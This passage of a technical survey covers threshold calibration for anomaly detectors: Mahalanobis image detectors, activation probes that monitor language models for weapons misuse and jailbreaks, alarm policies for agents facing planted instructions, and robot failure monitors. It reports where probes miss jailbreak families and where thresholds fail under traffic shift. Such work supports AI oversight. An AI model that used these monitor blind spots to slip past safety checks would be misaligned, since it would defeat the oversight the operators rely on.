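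No single threshold can fix this detector, because any threshold low enough to catch the unfamiliar images also flags nearly all the familiar images in the loose classes. The designer has to change the score or, equivalently, set a separate threshold for each class. A threshold of 860 for the tight classes would flag 5 per cent of their familiar images and nearly all the unfamiliar ones. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses per-class thresholds in a monitor for microscope images of tissue. The monitor measures each image's distance to the class that the network predicts and compares that distance with those of other images given the same prediction.

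Familiar images are enough to correct a threshold, but not to measure how well the detector ranks unfamiliar ones. Most studies report results that depend only on ranking, namely the AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Papers call this share a false-positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive result, but here it is called a miss rate. A detector that guesses at random has a miss rate of 95 per cent.

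### Testing the two assumptions

The detector's miss rate varies greatly between networks that classify almost equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers, SwinV2-B, which classifies 87.1 per cent of images correctly, and a version of ViT-B16, which classifies 84.5 per cent correctly. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar photographs that researchers have checked to make sure they contain no ImageNet objects, the Gaussian detector misses 58 per cent of images with SwinV2-B and 31 per cent with the ViT.

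To test the Gaussian assumption, Müller and Hein compared the lengths of feature vectors with the lengths of vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussians. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length. With 1,000 independent features of mean zero and variance 1, for example, 95 per cent of the lengths fall between 30.2 and 33.0. The lengths of the drawn vectors varied little, but those of SwinV2's feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. Plots of the features along individual directions also showed much heavier tails than a Gaussian has.

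Müller and Hein tested the assumption of a shared covariance by measuring how far each class's variance differs from the shared one, averaged over all directions. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2, a typical difference of about 50 per cent, and 0.05 for the ViT, or about 22 per cent. The ViT's feature lengths were also roughly what a Gaussian would produce. It was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned mixture of data augmentation and regularisation, and Müller and Hein do not know why this produces such well-behaved features.

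### Why the length of a feature vector matters

With SwinV2, images with longer feature vectors get higher scores, whether or not the images are familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the feature vectors of the unfamiliar NINCO images and leaving the ImageNet ones unchanged. The detector caught every NINCO image when the vectors were doubled in length, but missed every one when they were cut to about half their original length or shrunk to zero.

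A vector of zeros can pass as a normal photograph even when the Gaussian is correct. With 1,000 features of variance 1 and a class mean of length 20, the zero vector is at a squared distance of 400 from the mean. A real image of the class is typically at a squared distance of 1,000, and only one in a thousand is below 867. The zero vector is therefore abnormally close to the mean, but the detector flags only images that are too far away. A second threshold for small distances would work if the Gaussian were right, but on SwinV2, familiar images with short vectors also have small distances.

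This probably explains some of the detector's failures on very simple images. Black or single-colour pictures often produce weak activations and hence short feature vectors. In a test on 17 types of synthetic image that should be easy to detect, the Gaussian detector missed more than 10 per cent of the images for ten types with SwinV2 and for 14 with a ViT based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Vector length alone is not a reliable warning sign either, because unfamiliar photographs often have longer vectors than familiar ones, while synthetic noise tends to have shorter vectors.

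### What normalisation changes

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring, so only the vector's direction matters. If one class's vectors are twice as long as another's and proportionally more spread out, its variances are four times as large, and normalisation makes the two classes' variances equal. For SwinV2, the mean squared difference between class and shared variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the features came closer to a Gaussian along each direction Müller and Hein plotted.

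Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At a threshold that rejects 5 per cent of familiar images, the original detector's false alarms on SwinV2 came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, while the normalised detector's came from 728. If false alarms were random among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they would come from about 920 classes, so some classes are probably still looser than others.

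Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images. Normalisation lowered the average miss rate in 41 of them.

| Network | Miss rate, original features | Miss rate, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B16 with augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16 with augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
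| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The contrastively trained ResNet-50 is the clearest example of a wrong ranking. Its original miss rate was no better than guessing, although the threshold accepted exactly the intended 95 per cent of familiar images. Recalibration could not have helped, but changing the features cut the miss rate by more than half. The Gaussian already fitted well for the two augreg networks, and normalisation slightly worsened their ranking.

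Normalisation also removed all failures on synthetic images for the three networks whose results Müller and Hein highlight. For classifiers of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average miss rate fell from 52.5 to 44.1 per cent. Despite these large improvements, the normalised detector still misses about a third of unfamiliar images in the main ImageNet test while rejecting one familiar image in twenty.

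Normalised features can still cause numerical trouble, because the score divides by the variance in each direction and a tiny variance magnifies any error. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) therefore adds 0.00001 to every variance on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Dropping the directions with little variance could make detection worse. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that one ViT got its lowest miss rate mainly from those directions.

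### Using the distances to the other classes

The score uses only the smallest class distance. Kim and Yoon (2026) noticed in *MahaVar* that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while an unfamiliar image has more even distances. Their method keeps the normalised features, and its score is the smallest distance minus a multiple of the variance of the class distances.

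Suppose there are ten classes and two images each score 4 for their nearest class. The first scores 10 for every other class and the second scores 6. The original detector cannot separate them, but the variances of their scores are 3.24 and 0.36, so the new method treats the second image as more suspicious.

| Training data | Original Gaussian: AUROC, miss rate | Normalised: AUROC, miss rate | MahaVar: AUROC, miss rate |
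|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of three networks | 0.80, 63% | 0.88, 47% | 0.89, 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67, 91% | 0.83, 70% | 0.84, 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88, 67% | 0.91, 50% | 0.91, 46% |

Most of the improvement comes from normalisation. The variance term adds a little more, but without the distance it reaches an AUROC of only 0.60 on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon chose its weight using unfamiliar validation images. A version without an adjustable weight did about as well when they tested it on ResNet-50.

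Kim and Yoon explain the variance term by neural collapse, in which each class's features tend to cluster tightly around their mean late in training while the class means become equally spaced. A thousand equally spaced means require at least 999 feature dimensions. ViT-B has only 768, and its AUROC rose by 0.003, compared with 0.012 for ResNet-50 and Swin-B.

The proof that familiar images have the higher variance under idealised conditions covers few of the hard cases. With 1,000 classes, the main theorem applies only to unfamiliar images whose feature vectors are within about two degrees of perpendicular to every class mean. A further result drops this requirement but assumes that familiar images vary only in directions spanned by the class means.

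On CIFAR-10, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images had a slightly higher AUROC than MahaVar, and several detectors based on the classifier's outputs had lower miss rates. On ResNet-50, methods that rescale or prune the features did better than MahaVar, but two of the best, SCALE and ASH-S, fell to AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.23 on Swin-B.

### When the Gaussian score works

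Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detectors on two main kinds of network, four sets of training images and several training methods. For each combination, they identified the detectors they could not statistically distinguish from the best one.

Normalisation improved the Gaussian score in 93 per cent of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61 per cent on a ViT, but the normalised score still rarely reached the top group on these small datasets. On ImageNet, the normalised score was the best single detector in 34 per cent of comparisons, more often than any other, while the original score was best in 6 per cent.

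The original Gaussian score reached the top group for VGG-13 networks trained with Deep Gamblers, but only on images very different from the training data. Deep Gamblers adds an option to abstain, with a reward that the designer sets. With the other training methods, different detectors worked best on the same kinds of image, so changing the training method can change which detector works best, even with the same architecture.

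Janiak and colleagues also found that full normalisation is not always best. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 normalises it fully. Across 12 ImageNet networks, the average miss rate was 37.2 per cent with no normalisation and 36.0 per cent with full normalisation, but for two of the ViTs the original features gave miss rates about three percentage points lower than normalised ones. Choosing β separately for each network lowered the average to 35.3 per cent. Their rule for choosing β uses only familiar images and measures how many directions the features vary in locally and how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next.

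Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use eight measurements of a network's class means and classifier weights to predict which detectors would suit it. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Choosing the best detector from the predicted shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80 per cent, compared with always using the strongest single detector. On 47 ImageNet networks, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For most networks, an engineer therefore still has to test the Gaussian score on unfamiliar images to find out whether it ranks well, and the result may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar image.

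## Activation monitors on language models

Companies that run large language models try to detect users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. Distance from familiar data is a poor guide to harm, because a harmful request can look ordinary and a harmless one can be unusual. Engineers therefore train monitors on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. One type of monitor, the activation probe, uses the numbers the language model computes internally while it processes text.

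### A linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector x of several thousand numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

s = wᵀx + b.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into an estimated probability that the text is harmful. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent and a score of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training uses ordinary logistic regression to find the w and b that best fit these probabilities to the labels. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a probe of this kind on a single layer as the baseline approach.

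Probes need little extra computation because the language model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading all 46 layers of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, would need about 8 billion.

A probe's estimated probability of harm depends on how common harmful text was in its training data. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one request in 10,000 is harmful in use. A score of 3, which the probe converts to 95 per cent, then means a probability of about 0.2 per cent, even if the probe is otherwise perfectly calibrated. An operator is better off ignoring the probability and setting a threshold on the score.

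### From token scores to an alarm

The probe gives a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision per prompt. Averaging the scores can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.88, so a threshold of 0 misses the passage.

Using the highest score would catch it, but longer prompts have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and more than 99.9 per cent for one of 900,000.

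Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared rules of both kinds on requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the thresholds on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores flagged 0.5 per cent of the harmless long prompts but missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts. When the probe used the highest value of a running average instead, it missed 1.7 per cent of those attacks but flagged 13.6 per cent of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.0 per cent of the harmless short ones.

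A better design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Trained only on short prompts, it flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts and missed 3.0 per cent of the attacks. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

### Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues work at Anthropic, where a two-stage system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

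The system ran on real traffic for a month, up to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment, a trial that doesn't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05 per cent of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and other classifiers, setting each threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One text classifier with such a threshold flagged 0.038 per cent of production queries, below the nominal 0.1 per cent.

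The two-stage system kept false-alarm rates low without becoming easy to defeat. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

Kramár and colleagues at Google say their findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They choose a threshold by weighting errors instead of setting a maximum false-alarm rate. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. On test data, their selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions.

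Anthropic also uses probes against cyber misuse. It introduced six with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Cyber Security News, and Fortune (2026) reports that they flag potential misuse while the model is responding. Anthropic concedes in Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) that blocking suspicious traffic will cause friction for legitimate users. *Section 3*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber use. Anthropic gave the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, which may not all be probes, a wider safety margin than it chose for other models and accepted more false positives.

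### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether a monitor keeps its nominal false-positive rate when real users replace curated prompts. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content that it would normally refuse to produce. Their four detectors all read the internals of the language model:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful, and flags unusual patterns.
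- The linear probe is a logistic regression on one layer, trained on the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces, which measure the model's sensitivity to changes in its weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for signs that the model is about to refuse.

They ran each detector on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the thresholds to flag 5 per cent of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Then they measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

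| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly produce a realised rate of up to about 9 per cent. Twelve of the sixteen results are above that. Prompts from WildChat gave similar results.

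This happened partly because other Dolly prompts were among the harmless examples for MTK and the linear probe. Both detectors gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold based on Dolly was too low. The calibration set's small size was not the cause, because MTK's false-positive rate was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues used an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts.

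### What recalibration costs

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 separate ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's realised rates to between 3.2 and 5.4 per cent. It also reduced detection, because much of the earlier detection had come from thresholds that flagged far too many harmless prompts. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, MTK's detection rate fell from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent on Llama-2 and from 93.3 to 74.2 per cent on Llama-3. The linear probe's fell from 95.4 to 70.5 per cent on Llama-2 and from 76.5 to 40.3 per cent on Vicuna.

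The averages also hide large differences between families. On Llama-2, the recalibrated MTK detected 94 per cent of the AutoDAN family but only 11 per cent of SAA and 3 per cent of Zulu. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 42 per cent on any model.

The attackers in this study used published prompts and did not adapt them to the detectors, so detection could be worse against a determined attacker. But this linear probe read one layer and was trained on 1,600 examples, while Anthropic's reads every layer and was trained on a much larger dataset. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, only about 1.4 per cent of some 7,000 attack attempts succeeded against one of Anthropic's probes. Some of the attempts would presumably have failed without a monitor, so this does not mean the probe detected 98.6 per cent of them,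 but the result suggests that the weak results on small open models do not carry over directly.

### From AUROC to detection rate

MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 is 0.942, which sounds incompatible with detecting only 11 per cent of it. The intuition behind this probably comes from Gaussian scores. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are Gaussian with the same variance, and let d be the distance between their means in standard deviations. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean d and variance 2, so

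AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. A threshold with false-positive rate α is Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations above the harmless mean. Substituting for d gives

detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

With an AUROC of 0.942 and α = 0.05, the formula gives Φ(2.223 − 1.645), or 72 per cent. The table compares the formula's values with MTK's results at the recalibrated 5 per cent threshold.

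| Family and model | AUROC | Detection predicted by the formula | Detection observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 72% | 11.4% |
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 63% | 0.2% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 65% | 10.8% |
| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 57% | 3.4% |
| PAIR, Llama-2 | 0.936 | 69% | 76.8% |
| SAA, Mistral | 0.981 | 90% | 100% |

The actual false-positive rates were not exactly 5 per cent, but this explains little of the gap. On Llama-3 the rate was 3.2 per cent, and at that rate the formula still predicts 55 per cent detection.

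The formula fails because it assumes that harmful scores are as spread out as harmless ones. If every prompt in a family of harmful prompts gets the same score, and 5.8 per cent of harmless prompts score higher, the AUROC is 0.942. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of harmless prompts is then just above the family's score and detects none of the family, while one that flags 6 per cent detects all of it.

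MTK's scores for SAA on Llama-2 follow much the same pattern. When the false-positive rate rises from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent, detection rises from 11.4 to 100 per cent. If the harmful scores were Gaussian, their standard deviation would have to be about 3 per cent of that of the harmless scores to fit these figures. Such tight clustering is unsurprising, since the SAA prompts released with MTK all contain the same underlying request. But Tehabsim and colleagues also built a version with 850 different requests, and MTK detected only 11.2 per cent of those on Llama-2 and 0.7 per cent on Llama-3.

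The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent, so the part below 5 per cent contributes at most 0.05. A monitor can therefore have an AUROC as high as 0.95 and still detect nothing at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.99.

Some of the misses instead occur because the monitor ranks inputs wrongly. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 is 0.09, far worse than guessing, so no reasonable threshold would help.

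### Changing the reference prompts

A detector's reference prompts matter as much as its calibration prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference set, its detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The seeds determine the reference set, among other things, and those configured by MTK's developers ranked first or second out of 50 by average AUROC on every model. Results from a single reference set can therefore be quite unrepresentative.

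In a controlled test, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, none of which appeared in the evaluation. They then recalibrated the 5 per cent threshold.

| Model | SAA detected, before | SAA detected, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
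| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

The new prompts greatly improved detection of SAA on three of the models. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones did not, so the improvement came from the new prompts' resemblance to SAA. But average detection of the other eleven families fell on every model, and it collapsed on Mistral. On Llama-2, the ordinary replacements reduced average detection just as much, so the fall there may have little to do with SAA.

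The way MTK works helps explain the Mistral result. MTK detects departures from the patterns of harmless prompts, but a prompt can be harmful without departing from them in a way that MTK measures. Adding harmful examples to its reference set changes the patterns for all prompts, which doesn't necessarily make harmful ones stand out more.

### Alarms per task

A chatbot monitor can count alarms per prompt. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, so its monitor can raise an alarm many times during one task. The person who has to respond usually cares whether the monitor raised any alarm during the task. OpenAI, for example, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory as it develops instead of single actions.

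Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly the two rates diverge. If each of n checks on a harmless task has an independent false-alarm probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 22.6 per cent for five independent checks, 40.1 per cent for ten and 64.2 per cent for twenty. To keep the rate per task at 5 per cent over ten checks, the rate per check must be about 0.5 per cent.

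Checks within a task are rarely independent. With ten checks per task and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5 per cent, if a task that raises one false alarm does so at every check, to 50 per cent, if no task raises more than one. An operator can avoid the problem by taking the highest score in each harmless calibration task and setting the threshold on those maxima. This works however the checks within a task depend on one another, but each task then counts as only one calibration case.

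### Why certification takes 59 cases

A quantile threshold meets its nominal false-alarm rate only on average over calibration sets. Gao instead requires 95 per cent confidence that the chosen threshold's own rate is within the budget.

The strictest usable threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. Let c be the score that exactly 5 per cent of harmless tasks exceed. The threshold's false-alarm rate is above 5 per cent only if all m calibration tasks score below c, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This is 5.1 per cent for 58 tasks and 4.8 per cent for 59, so 59 is the minimum. For a budget α and an allowed failure probability δ, the rule is

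m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Cases needed to meet it on average | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Confidence therefore requires about three times as many cases. Learn-then-Test, a general framework for calibrating predictive algorithms, provides similar certificates for other error rates.

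Using the minimum of 59 cases also makes the threshold very cautious. A new harmless task exceeds the highest of 59 scores only 1.7 per cent of the time on average, which is so far below the allowed false-alarm rate that the operator loses detections. With 372 cases, the operator can set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, which new harmless tasks exceed 3.2 per cent of the time on average.

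### A 10 per cent budget on AgentDojo

Gao applied this rule to AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads tool output containing planted instructions. Just before the agent's next action, the monitor read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that runs the agent, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any safe attempt.

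The calibration set had 100 cases, enough to certify thresholds at both 5 and 10 per cent. At the 10 per cent threshold, the activation monitor gave false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7 per cent). A monitor that combined activations with the visible text gave false alarms in 15 (20.0 per cent).

The samples are small, and the 95 per cent interval for 14 out of 75 is 10.6 to 29.3 per cent. But if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17 per cent, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases in some relevant way. A monitor that used only the text gave 15 false alarms, so the problem was not specific to activations.

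Another monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At its 5 per cent threshold, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the evidence insufficient. Zero out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9 per cent, which would still be too low to be of much use.

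The results also depend on the use of ten attempts per case. In a later analysis with one attempt per case, the combined monitor's 10 per cent threshold gave false alarms in 4 of 34 cases, close to the budget. An operator whose agent attempts each task once should not rely on the thresholds or error rates from the ten-attempt test.

### Where activations helped

Adding activations improved detection in two of Gao's four settings, Models Under Pressure (MUP) and LASR. In MUP, the monitor identifies high-stakes requests. In LASR, it predicts, before a small Llama model writes its first token, whether the model will refuse a request. The table compares a text-only monitor with one that also uses activations, both at certified 5 per cent thresholds.

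| Setting | Detection, text only | Detection, text and activations | False alarms, text only | False alarms, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 37.8% | 64.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| LASR | 61.3% | 71.9% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

The 95 per cent intervals for the gains were 15 to 43 percentage points on MUP and 8 to 14 on LASR. At the 10 per cent thresholds the gains were smaller, and on MUP the interval included zero. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that did not.

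The equal-variance formula underestimates detection here. Given the combined monitor's AUROC of 0.957 on MUP and its realised false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, the formula predicts 48 per cent detection, but the monitor achieved 64 per cent.

Gao points out that a model computes its activations from what it has read, so they cannot contain information missing from that input. An ideal reader of the text could do at least as well. The gain comes from the limits of the text monitor. On MUP, that monitor used only word-based features, so a better one might have reduced the gain. The probe is still useful if it gets the same result with a fraction of the compute.

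### Matching the remedy to the failure

An operator with too few calibration cases cannot certify any useful threshold. In Gao's fourth setting, a web agent, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, and even a 10 per cent false-alarm budget needs 29. Gao's procedure then sets no threshold and raises no alarms, and Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success. The operator can fix this by collecting more independent harmless tasks or accepting a larger budget, but not by running extra checks or attempts on the same tasks.

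When harmful scores overlap with the highest harmless ones, as MTK's SAA scores do, more calibration cases can help place the 5 per cent threshold exactly, but those harmful scores will still fall below it. Fixing this requires a different score, which might come from new training or reference examples, or from a second monitor that makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers.

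A second stage also allows a looser first threshold. Raising MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent would catch all of SAA. That rate would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user, but acceptable if an alarm only sent the prompt to a slower, more accurate classifier. The final detection rate would then depend on that classifier.

Training can also concentrate on the low false-positive rates that matter in use. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor this way for the 10 per cent false-positive budget. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent with fewer false alarms. At 5 per cent, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9 to 57.4 per cent, so it is not yet a dependable remedy.

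When the traffic has changed, the operator needs recent harmless cases from the monitor's own deployment to recalibrate it. Adding more Dolly prompts would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate, but operators should then measure detection again, because it may have fallen as sharply as MTK's did.

A single threshold can also keep false alarms within the limit overall but exceed it for one group of users. In AgentDojo, the text monitor's 5 per cent threshold gave false alarms in 2.7 per cent of all cases but in 14.3 per cent of those involving the messaging service Slack. Separate thresholds for each kind of task or length of prompt would help, but each group would then need its own 59 cases. Updating the language model changes its activations, so the operator would have to recheck the probe and its thresholds even if users'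 requests stayed the same.

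## Robot failure monitors that assume no noise distribution

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can fail when the lighting changes or the objects are unfamiliar, sometimes after a reasonable start. Engineers want a warning before the gripper drops something or hits someone. Nobody has a credible formula for the distribution of such a network's errors, so recent monitors use methods that work without one.

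### Three warnings per episode

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated tasks. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal camera images, and in 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image.

A linear probe was trained on one layer's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within the failed episodes, it ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measures how much the robot's actions change when the image shifts slightly reached 0.496, no better than guessing.

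The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high, because the test episodes started from the same simulated scenes as the training episodes and the probe may partly have recognised them. Mahato and Ren claim only that the steps before a failure are separable in retrospect. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

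They then set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the single-step scores from episodes with normal images. Even on the episodes used to set the threshold, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode, because the threshold limits the share of steps with a warning and an episode has hundreds of steps. OpenVLA fails many normal episodes too, so some of these warnings may have been right, but no operator could respond to so many.

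### Conformal calibration of whole episodes

Conformal calibration means setting a threshold at a quantile of calibration scores. It can avoid this problem if the engineer uses only the highest score from each successful calibration episode, as with agents' tasks. With 80 such episodes and a 10 per cent target, the threshold is the 73rd-lowest of these maxima, and a new successful episode has an 8/81 (9.9 per cent) chance of exceeding it.

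This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeable episodes and bounds only the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. With 80 calibration episodes, the threshold an engineer gets has a 45 per cent chance of a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. The guarantee also does not cover detection, so a monitor that gave every episode a random score would satisfy it.

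### Certifying two error rates at once

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, certifies the chosen threshold itself. Unlike the order-statistic rule for activation monitors, it can cover several error rates together. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in a five-step procedure to limit false alarms and guarantee a share of early detections, meaning alarms at or before the moment a failure becomes apparent.

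1. Set the targets. The engineer might allow false alarms in at most 20 per cent of successful episodes and require early detection of at least 35 per cent of failures, with 90 per cent confidence that both hold.
2. List the candidate thresholds. Podolinsky and colleagues use 181.
3. Test each candidate. Count its false alarms on the calibration successes, and calculate the probability of seeing so few if the true rate were 20 per cent. Do the same for missed failures, and keep the larger of the two probabilities.
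4. Accept the candidates for which that probability is small enough. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The procedure therefore starts from 40 places in the list and divides the allowed 10 per cent chance of error among them, which leaves 0.25 per cent for each. From each start it moves along the list until a threshold fails.
5. Use the accepted threshold that detected the most calibration failures early. If no threshold passes, abstain.

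The test is demanding. With 80 successes and 100 failures for calibration, a threshold passes at the targets above only if it gives false alarms on at most 6 of the successes (7.5 per cent) and detects at least 50 of the failures early. If the false-alarm limit is 10 per cent, it may give only one false alarm in the 80 successes.

### Fourteen runs

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor is a small recurrent network that reads the internal activations of GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA. They tested the calibration methods in 14 runs on simulated tasks. In each run they set some tasks aside as unseen, and in eight runs the unseen tasks made up a whole skill, such as pushing buttons. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. Gemini, Google's language model, labelled the time of each failure from video.

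For each false-alarm limit, the table lists the early-detection target that Learn-then-Test certified together with that limit, and compares Learn-then-Test with conformal calibration. The Learn-then-Test figures cover only the runs that the method certified.

| False-alarm limit | Certified early detection | Runs certified | Average false alarms on seen tasks: Learn-then-Test, conformal | Runs within the limit on unseen tasks: Learn-then-Test, conformal |
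|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | –, 9.3% | –, 7 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3%, 14.2% | 6 of 7, 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4%, 19.2% | 5 of 7, 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4%, 25.1% | 6 of 8, 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2%, 28.6% | 6 of 7, 0 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1%, 37.6% | 6 of 10, 0 of 14 |
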